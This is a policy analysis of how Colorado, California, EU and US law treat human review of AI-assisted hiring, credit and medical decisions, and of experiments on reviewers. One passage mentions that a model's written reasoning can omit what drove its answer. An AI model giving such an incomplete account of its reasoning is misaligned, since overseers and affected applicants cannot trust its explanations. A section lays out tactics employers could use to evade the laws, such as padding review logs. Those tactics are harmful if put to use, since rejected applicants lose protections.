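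The agency's November 2024 draft had a wider definition that also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. By May 2025 the agency had dropped that wording. Williams (2025), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy nonprofit, complained to the agency's board that each revision had made the drafts less protective as pressure from the technology industry grew. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, presents the final wording as an example for Colorado to follow.

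California also exempts a business if its annual revenue is below about $28 million, it handles the data of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households, and it earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such exemption, and its law also applies to nonprofits.

### Colorado replaces one threshold with another

In 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American statute on AI in consequential decisions. It covered "high-risk" systems, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The statute defined a substantial factor more broadly than the phrase suggests, as one that assists in making the decision and is *capable* of altering its outcome.

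The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that it went from introduction to the governor's signature in 13 days. The House passed the final version by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate then approved it by 34 to 1.

Under the new statute, the duties apply if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

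The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" makes the test harder to apply. An investigator can establish whether a score can alter an outcome by reading the employer's hiring instructions, but whether it did affect an outcome depends on how a particular recruiter made a particular decision. The legislators seem to have expected difficulty, because Senate Bill 26-189 expressly lets the attorney general clarify the term with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators".

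Colorado's new law also made more depend on whether a person or the AI made the decision. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, it drops the requirements to conduct impact assessments, adopt a risk management policy and report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. Deployers' remaining duties are mostly to the people they make decisions about, such as providing notices and reviews. The law's scope is narrower in some respects but broader in another. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a decision now only has to "relate to" a person's access to something like a job or a loan, whereas the old law required a material legal or similarly significant effect.

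### The presumption of material influence

The attorney general used the power to set presumptions. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two standards for when a factor is trivial, which the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) compares. Under the stricter standard, a factor was trivial only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, a factor could be trivial merely because other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

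Both versions started with the department presuming material influence if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker either reviewed it or saw data it had screened, and it was consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top, and says the description fits most résumé-ranking software.

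The versions differed most in how an employer could rebut the presumption. Under the stricter version, the employer needed evidence that the output had little chance to affect the decision. It could show that the decision-maker never viewed the output, recorded her own judgment first, decided against it, or relied on other documented factors that determined the decision. Under the looser version, the employer could show a sound process, in which the decision-maker reviewed "substantial information" other than the output, reached a result consistent with that information, and had the authority and understanding to do so. According to Byte Back (2026), a data privacy blog, employers would find it easier to escape the law under the looser version, given how they work today.

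An interim draft of 6 October adopted the looser version. According to Crenshaw, it also let employers cite consistently applied hard cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision. It kept the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. As Staney quotes them, they presume that a tool materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at its score, ranking, classification or recommendation for the applicant "before or during the decision-making process". The quoted wording does not require the tool's output to match the hiring decision, so the attorney general appears to have removed that condition. The rules' main hiring example supports this reading, because the only reason it gives for the presumption is that the decision-maker saw the score.

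In that example, a manager interviews the candidates and studies samples of their work, but also sees the software's score for each one. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". In a variant, the manager picks whoever the software ranked first without considering anything else, and so cannot rebut the presumption.

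The evidence an employer can use is close to that in the looser August version. The employer can show that the person deciding independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that she had the time reasonably needed for this, the authority to do her own review and expertise in the subject, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. Staney quotes Fisher Phillips's conclusion about the adopted text: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

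The inconsistency item is the weakest of these. If software recommends a deposit of three months' rent and the landlord asks for two and a half, the decision differs from the output, but the landlord might have asked for only one month's rent without the software. The item's wording could also refer to the employer's other decisions, in which case overriding the score on a few unimportant applications might help the employer defend hundreds of decisions in which nobody questioned it.

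Rebutting the presumption means that the statute's duties do not apply to the decision. It does not settle whether anyone discriminated, and failing to rebut the presumption does not mean that the tool was unfair or wrong.

Staney wrote on 3 December that Colorado's rules had been adopted but were not yet final. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) also reports their adoption. The statute applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, but a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

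### Deadlines once a tool is covered

A deployer has to give notice before it uses a covered tool, although a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, which is one that denies, ends or worsens a person's access to something like a job or a loan, more specific deadlines apply:

| Event | What the deployer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decision | Send a disclosure that explains the tool's role | 30 days |
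| The person asks for more information | Answer the request | 15 days |
| The person asks for human review | Confirm the request | 10 days |
| The person asks for human review | Complete the review | 45 days |

An applicant who receives her disclosure on the last permitted day and replies at once could therefore wait 75 days after the rejection for the result of a review. Many employers will have filled the job by then. The schedule makes more sense for decisions with continuing effects, such as a reduced benefit or a closed bank account.

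The adopted rules forbid using AI to assist in the human review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reported the same ban in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft. According to Ogletree Deakins, that draft also called for an independent reviewer who, "whenever feasible", would be neither the original decision-maker nor one of their subordinates. The statute grants the right to a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules spell out when a company can decline a request. The adopted rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, which the August draft's definition of financial services did not mention.

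### The same recruiter under four laws

These tests diverge in the case of the recruiter who rejected an applicant with a match score of 2 out of 5. Suppose each law applied to her employer, and she understood the scores and had full authority to ignore them. No court has ruled on exactly these facts, but the results would probably be as follows.

| What the recruiter did | EU | UK | California | Colorado |
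|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the applicant on the score alone | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Skimmed the résumé for 30 seconds and followed the score | Probably covered | Arguable | Arguable | Presumed covered, with a weak rebuttal |
| Studied the résumé, leaned towards an interview, then gave way to the score | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Presumed covered, with a good rebuttal |
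| Studied the résumé and would have rejected the applicant anyway | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Presumed covered, with a good rebuttal |

The score changed the result in the third row but not in the fourth, yet the recruiter's employer has the same legal position in both under all of these laws. All four tests are fairly good at identifying a recruiter who did no work of her own, but none can identify one who did the work and then deferred to the score.

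### Objections from business and from privacy groups

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the October draft of the rule confused correlation with causation, particularly in the words "consistent with the outcome". He wrote that the draft penalised accuracy because it applied whenever the tool agreed with a good reviewer. He also argued that it went beyond the statute, which requires the output to affect the outcome and not merely match it, and that it removed the incentive to have a person review the output at all. He asked the department to strike the quoted words and to use the rebuttal factors, such as authority and independent review, as the test.

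The attorney general seems to have struck the words, but the result is probably not what the Chamber wanted. Suppose a recruiter sees scores for 100 applicants and decides against the tool's recommendation in 10 cases. The October wording would have applied the presumption to the 90 decisions that matched the recommendation, while the adopted wording applies it to all 100. The rule now treats seeing the score as enough evidence of influence, although it is even weaker evidence than agreeing with the recommendation.

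Whether that is a fault depends on the presumption's purpose. If it were a finding about what happened, it would be wrong in many cases, and Crenshaw would be right. It is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce evidence, because the employer decides what its recruiters record and the applicant has no access to those records. The Amsterdam judges treated Uber in much the same way. The claim that the rule goes beyond the statute is also weak as applied to the presumption, because the legislature expressly authorised presumptions on this term.

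The point about incentives is the weakest when applied to the adopted text, because the rule rewards human review. An employer can probably rebut the presumption if its managers study work samples and interview candidates, but cannot if they hire the top name on a list. The rule may discourage quick but honest reviews. An experienced recruiter can sometimes tell in a minute that an applicant lacks a required licence, but she now has to record that review if her employer wants to avoid the duties.

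EPIC, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. In July, before any draft rules existed, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) urged the department to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" that the statute might create. EPIC reports that its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", though EPIC still called the draft a positive step.

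The adopted presumption answers part of this complaint. An employer can no longer stay outside the law by pointing to a recruiter's signature, and it must answer for more decisions now that the consistency condition appears to be gone. But the presumption helps only if someone applies it, and the employer is the first to do so. An employer that believes it can rebut the presumption will treat its tool as outside the law and send no disclosure, so the rejected applicant will not learn that there was a score or that anyone might dispute its role. Because the statute no longer requires impact assessments and risk reports, the attorney general may not learn of the score either.

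Even if he does, the employer has some protection. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must normally give a violator 60 days to fix the violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the department's work under the Act in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little staff time for checking whether recruiters across the state read the résumés they say they read. On this evidence, the adopted rules leave more reason for EPIC's worry about evasion than for the Chamber's worry about causation, though more because of the statute than because of anything the attorney general wrote.

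### How to game each test

The oldest way to evade these tests is to add a nominal reviewer. Under a literal reading of "solely", one employee who clicks "confirm" on each rejection would be enough. Since the Uber judgment, a company in the EU also needs records of the reviewer's qualifications and some evidence that she looked at the case. In California, it needs a reviewer who is trained to interpret the scores, opens the other documents and has written authority to disagree. Companies can meet these requirements at little expense, and the reviewer never has to disagree with the AI. A low override rate would not show that her review was nominal, since Ana and Ben had the same rate.

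Whether the SCHUFA ruling applies depends on how heavily a lender relies on the score. A lender that wants to avoid the ruling could add two or three other factors to its procedure, so that a low score leads to refusal somewhat less often, or instruct its officers in writing never to rely on the score alone. If the new factors mostly repeat information already in the score, such as missed payments, the decisions will hardly change. Similarly, a public body in Britain could respond to Tameside by attaching a page of caveats to every AI recommendation and having the official sign to confirm they have read it.

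In Colorado, relabelling the output is the more promising method. The statute excludes any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". A developer could therefore replace the score of 2 out of 5 with a short paragraph, such as "Seven years in retail. No experience of managing a budget. Two gaps in employment." A recruiter who reads fifty of these paragraphs will easily be able to tell which applicants would have scored well.

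The legislators anticipated some of this. A second exclusion covers decisions in which the software only summarises, provided the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the result. A summary that describes an applicant as likely to need close supervision contains an inference, and a list that puts the best matches first is a ranking, regardless of how the developer labels them. But the paragraph about the retail worker contains only facts from her résumé. The influence comes from the model's selection of those facts, and the statute has no clear term for that. An employer that treats the tool as exempt also has no duty under the Act to keep the summaries, so an investigator may have nothing to compare with the résumés.

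A separate exclusion covers general-purpose chatbots that converse with consumers, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such use. A chatbot company can meet the policy condition with one sentence in its terms. The exclusion should not protect an employer whose recruiters paste résumés into the chatbot to decide whom to interview. Those recruiters intend to use it for a consequential decision, although proving that would require the chat records.

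Employers could also use the software earlier in the process. Suppose a program cuts 500 applicants to 20, and the recruiter carefully interviews all 20 but never sees the other 480 scores. Her records would be thorough, but they would cover only the people she interviewed, not the 480 the program rejected. This approach should fail in California because no human took part in those rejections. It should also fail in Colorado because the statute lists "constraining" and "ranking" among the ways an output can affect an outcome. But if the presumption covers only outputs that somebody reviewed, the employer would still benefit, because the attorney general would have to prove that the output influenced the decision.

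Finally, an employer can produce the evidence of human judgment needed for a rebuttal even if no one exercised that judgment. This is harder in Colorado than in California because Colorado requires that the reviewer have the time reasonably necessary for the review. A log showing 87 applications opened in 20 minutes, or about 14 seconds each, would refute a claim of careful review. But software can keep each file on the screen for four minutes before it lets the recruiter continue. The log would then show nearly six hours of review, whether she spent them reading the files or answering email.

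## Duties to record, explain and review AI outputs

An employer that keeps its own records of human review can shape them to its own advantage. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that treats AI systems much like other regulated products, gives the employer less control over the evidence. It requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to build software that keeps a log and to tell the employer how to interpret the output. In the United States, by contrast, a lender must give specific reasons when it refuses credit, and some medical software can go on sale without government review only if doctors can check its advice themselves.

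The AI Act also depends less on who made the decision. Its main duties cover high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk purposes, including filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. A developer can avoid the classification if its system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but never if the system profiles people. The software that scored an applicant 2 out of 5 profiled her, so it would be high-risk even if the recruiter studied her résumé for an hour.

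### What the log has to contain

The Act's logging rule, *Article 12* in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the log must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

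The article sets no such minimum for hiring tools or credit scores. A developer could argue that logging usage times, errors and version numbers is enough. A regulator could reply that the log must make the system traceable for its purpose, and that nobody can trace a rejection without a record of the score.

Even a log of every score would not show how the recruiter used the scores. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight rather than from the model's output alone. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, which would help only partly. For the loan officers Ana and Ben, an override log would list the 10 recommendations each of them rejected. It would omit the 30 cases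 in which Ben disagreed at first and then accepted the recommendation, which are the cases a regulator would most want to examine.

*Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. An employer that rents a hiring tool over the internet may control none. Colorado's minimum is three years, and California requires police to keep the first draft of an AI-written report for as long as the report itself. Six months may be too short for a rejected applicant who has to find out that a score existed, obtain an explanation, and then decide whether to complain.

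### Who oversees the system, and what they must know

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require every system to have such features.

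Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and, where necessary, stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and the text of the article on the law firm activeMind.legal's website mentions decision-support systems in particular.

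Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove that they do. It says companies need to be able to state who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should prompt her to intervene and who she passes problems to.

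Deployers also have to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Unlike in Colorado, an employer that believed it could show independent human judgment would still have to give this notice, so the applicant would at least learn that the employer used the system. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

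### Why over-reliance is hard to prove

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the rule on automation bias is difficult to enforce. The rule concerns awareness of the bias, which is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably look for signs of its absence in reviewers' decisions. But one bad decision rarely proves bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists usually detect automation bias in experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting a company's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

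A harder problem is that nobody may know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a developer states that its software should select people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's threshold, but the overseer considers the shortlist fair. She may have trusted the software too much or had good reasons. EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the developer's threshold, since courts have relied more on context than on fixed ratios. With numbers this small, one more woman on the shortlist would have made the rates equal.

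This objection applies to over-reliance more than to influence. A lender can measure how much the tool changes Ben's decisions by hiding the recommendation in a random half of his cases, without knowing the correct answers. To show over-reliance, the lender would also have to know that the tool was wrong often enough for Ben to have done better by himself. The lender never learns whether the tool was wrong about the applicants Ben rejected.

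Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical way to prove automation bias for now. An expert could, for example, check timestamps for signs of inattention or examine the training that reviewers received. This seems a sensible substitute, because a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each file cannot test the score properly, whatever the right answer is. However, Article 14 addresses the developer, while the deployer sets the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes of bias, because Article 26 already requires them to train and support the people who oversee the system. Without that reading, a developer could add a warning about automation bias to its manual, and the employer could keep giving each recruiter 400 applications a day.

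Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about reviewers who learn to distrust the software too much. The developer might encourage overrides to protect itself, and the deployer and the applicants would then suffer from the extra mistakes. The Act names only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think this omission could reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide.

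### The right to an explanation

Under *Article 86* in the European Commission's text, a person can ask a deployer to explain decisions it takes "on the basis of" the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The word "solely" does not appear in the article, so a recruiter's involvement alone does not remove the right.

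An employer might tell an applicant, "Our software gave you a low score, which our recruiter considered together with your résumé." This describes the software's role accurately, but she can't act on it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer organisation, says that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, the applicant would need to know what lowered her score, so that she could point out a mistake in the data or a criterion unrelated to the job.

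The EU's Court of Justice had already set a similar standard under the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment suggested she might not pay. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough.

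The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could say that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. A company can produce such an answer by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. But usually any one of several changes would have reversed the result, and the company chooses which one to mention. If either fewer missed payments or a different postcode would have been enough, it will probably mention the payments.

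The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that claims this must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right case by case. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret. This is a fair compromise if the authority has staff who can evaluate a scoring model. The ruling covers automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, including those where a lender draws strongly on an agency's score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions in which a person played a real part.

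### The postponement and what it leaves in force

Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made the compliance burden heavier than expected. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The delay is longer, until August 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

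| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Start date for hiring and credit systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build a system that keeps logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Developer | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system for human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, keep logs and notify people | 2 December 2027 |
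| 86 | Deployer | Explain decisions to people who ask | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but open to dispute |

The last row is uncertain because of how legislators worded the delay. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is in the ninth chapter, so read literally it has applied since August. An employer could object that no system is high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. If the applicant is right, employers already owe explanations, although nobody yet has to keep the logs or tell applicants that a system was involved.

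Some systems may escape these duties for much longer. The Act has a grace period for systems that reach the market before their deadline, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment clarified who benefits from it. In general, the duties apply to such a system only if its developer later makes significant changes to the design. Developers of hiring software update their products often, so whether their systems stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. A developer that wants to stay exempt has a reason to put off improvements.

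### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons, and the lender must either state them or tell her that she can request them. Under the Act's implementing regulation, it isn't enough to say that she missed the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

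A lender whose model uses 518 variables, like the one Blattner and colleagues tested, therefore has to pick about four of them. The commentary accepts more than one way to do this. Suppose an applicant's score consists of 20 points for payment history and 10 for income. Applicants who only just passed averaged 25 and 18, so her biggest shortfall against them is in income, at 8 points. All applicants together averaged 35 and 20, so her biggest shortfall against them is in payment history, at 15 points. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they would lead her to work on different things.

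The choice is harder with a complex model, because the effect of one variable may depend on another. A short credit history might count against an applicant only if they have also moved house recently. If the lender lists only the short history, it has named a contributing factor but has not really explained the refusal.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the Act, warned lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the real reason was different. The bureau has since moved to end liability under the Act for lending rules that have unequal effects on different groups. The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so only Congress can abolish it. That duty may matter more now, since a rejected applicant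 who can no longer rely on statistics about unequal effects will need other evidence of what the lender did.

Under the credit rule, applicants can sue a lender that gives no reasons for its decision or gives false ones. Colorado's new disclosure duties cover jobs and housing as well as loans, but leave enforcement to the attorney general. The credit rule is also easier to apply, because the lender must give reasons whether a loan officer, a model or both made the decision. But the applicant sees only the reasons, not the model, so she usually cannot tell whether they are accurate.

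### The deployer owes the explanation, but the developer has the evidence

A deployer may not know why its own tool produced a score. Piernot and Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log what they sent and what came back, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents the system retrieved, or the thresholds that turned the model's answer into a result. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to establish which configuration rejected an applicant.

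Hiring software can involve at least three companies, including the model's developer, the builder of the recruitment system and the employer. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system built around another company's general-purpose model. The model extracts facts from a résumé, converts them into numbers and compares them with the job description, and the system then ranks the applicants for a recruiter. The AI Act makes the company that builds the recruitment system responsible for its compliance. That company may not know how the model was trained or why one résumé was ranked above another, in which case it cannot give the employer that information.

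Suppose an employer in this position receives a request under Article 86. It can say that the software ranked the applicant 48th out of 60 and that the recruiter interviewed the top ten. To find out why she ranked 48th, it asks the hiring-software company, which can supply the match score and perhaps the facts the model extracted. Those facts might reveal an obvious mistake, such as a missing qualification. If they are all correct, the next step is to ask the model's developer, which may never have stored the query sent to the model. Asking the model would not solve this, because its written reasoning can omit what drove its answer, as Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026).

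Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them, and those companies must give instructions to the deployer. These documents describe what a system can generally do and where it tends to fail, but they do not explain why it ranked a particular applicant 48th, which is what she would ask.

The SCHUFA ruling closed part of this gap for credit scores by making the agency that calculates a score answerable to the person scored. Article 86 instead places the duty on the deployer alone. That helps the applicant, who knows which employer rejected her but probably not whose model it used. A law could keep the employer as her point of contact and require each supplier to answer the employer within a fixed time. Without such a law, the employer has to negotiate access to records before it buys the software. A large bank may manage that,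 but a firm with 30 employees usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

US medical law deals with the problem before the software goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to "rely primarily on" it.

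A program that suggests a blood thinner can probably meet the last condition if it displays the patient's test results and the guideline passage it applied. The doctor can read both and decide whether the guideline fits. If a program combines 400 variables into an 83% risk of deterioration, the doctor has little to review, and the developer may have to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The law therefore lets developers choose between making advice that users can check and having a regulator check the product.

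In its current guidance on this test, issued in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and its test results, and to tell the doctor about missing information that could affect the advice. The agency does not think a doctor can properly review advice in an emergency, so software that raises an alarm about sepsis will generally count as a device. In the previous version, from 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

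That change is reasonable where only one treatment is appropriate, since adding bad alternatives would help nobody. However, the developer decides whether that is the case, and it doesn't have to ask the FDA before treating its product as exempt. A single answer is also easier to accept without thinking than a list.

A more basic limit of the test is that it covers only whether a doctor can review the basis of the advice, not whether she does. Wei and colleagues showed why a cautious doctor may follow a tool to limit her liability, and clear references to a guideline would not remove that incentive. If the tool is a neural network, a plain-language account of its logic may describe the kind of model without letting her check its conclusion about her patient.

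### Model-risk rules for banks

Bank regulators expect someone at the bank to understand a model well enough to challenge it, even if the loan officer does not. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other federal agencies, calls this "effective challenge". Those who do it need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They should examine the model's design, compare its predictions with what later happened and keep monitoring it.

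The guidance also covers models that a bank buys. The same principles apply even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method, so the bank should still learn how the model works and test whether its results are accurate. This addresses the evidence gap better than most laws do, because the bank should investigate before a customer complains. However, the guidance, which replaced a 2011 version, states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can act only if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

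It also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a chatbot's summary of the same applicant's file. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, says that these technologies are changing quickly and that a request for information about banks' use of them will follow. The same bulletin withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. An article in American Banker argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

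The guidance also has a weakness for rejected borrowers, because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses only some interest. Comparing predictions with outcomes will not reveal the mistake, because the bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

From May 2027, a guideline from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply to all federally regulated banks and insurers, whatever their size. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. The regulator expects smaller institutions to do this in proportion to their size and complexity.

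*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that banking industry participants in Britain described traditional methods of validation and control as under strain now that generative and agentic systems are entering core processes. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, cast doubt on the human in the loop as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

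If a bank's software produces 10,000 recommendations a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. If the bank employs only six reviewers, they have about 18 seconds for each recommendation. The bank would probably learn more if those six people thoroughly examined a few hundred random cases and had the power to suspend the model, and if a senior executive had to answer for the results.

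Holding an executive accountable for a system's overall error rate does little for a customer whose loan the bank refused because of a mistake in her file. The executive can answer for an error rate of 2% without anyone looking at her case. She still needs someone who will read her file when she complains and who can reverse the decision. This requires far fewer reviewers than checking every output, because only some customers complain, but the bank must also give her enough information to know that she has reason to complain.

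## Experiments on human reviewers of AI advice

Laws on AI advice usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. It is rarely clear whether the loan officers, recruiters and doctors who do this work succeed, because nobody knows what they would have decided without the software or, often, what the right decision was. Experiments can address this problem because researchers control the advice and can have a comparable group do the same task without it.

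### Three assumptions about reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful", but Green found three conditions in them. The reviewer must be free to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act later imposed similar conditions on high-risk systems.

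Green argued that the evidence gave little support to any of the three. Freedom to override the advice helps only if people override it when it is wrong. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but many did so by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help people understand the advice sometimes made them trust it more even when it was wrong. People also kept relying too heavily on automated systems after training and explicit instructions to check them.

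Even people who did not simply follow the advice had trouble judging independently. In simulated cases, judges and law students who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, than those who did not. Green thinks this undermines the Wisconsin court's ruling in the Loomis case, which accepted the use of a risk score because it had not changed the sentence. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never do so.

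Later experiments support Green's main claim that reviewers let bad advice through, but the results vary. Some reviewers follow advice closely and others largely ignore it, and in a few settings people with AI have done better than people without it.

### Reviewers who pass on an AI's bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had found these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and student group memberships indicated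 each applicant's race.

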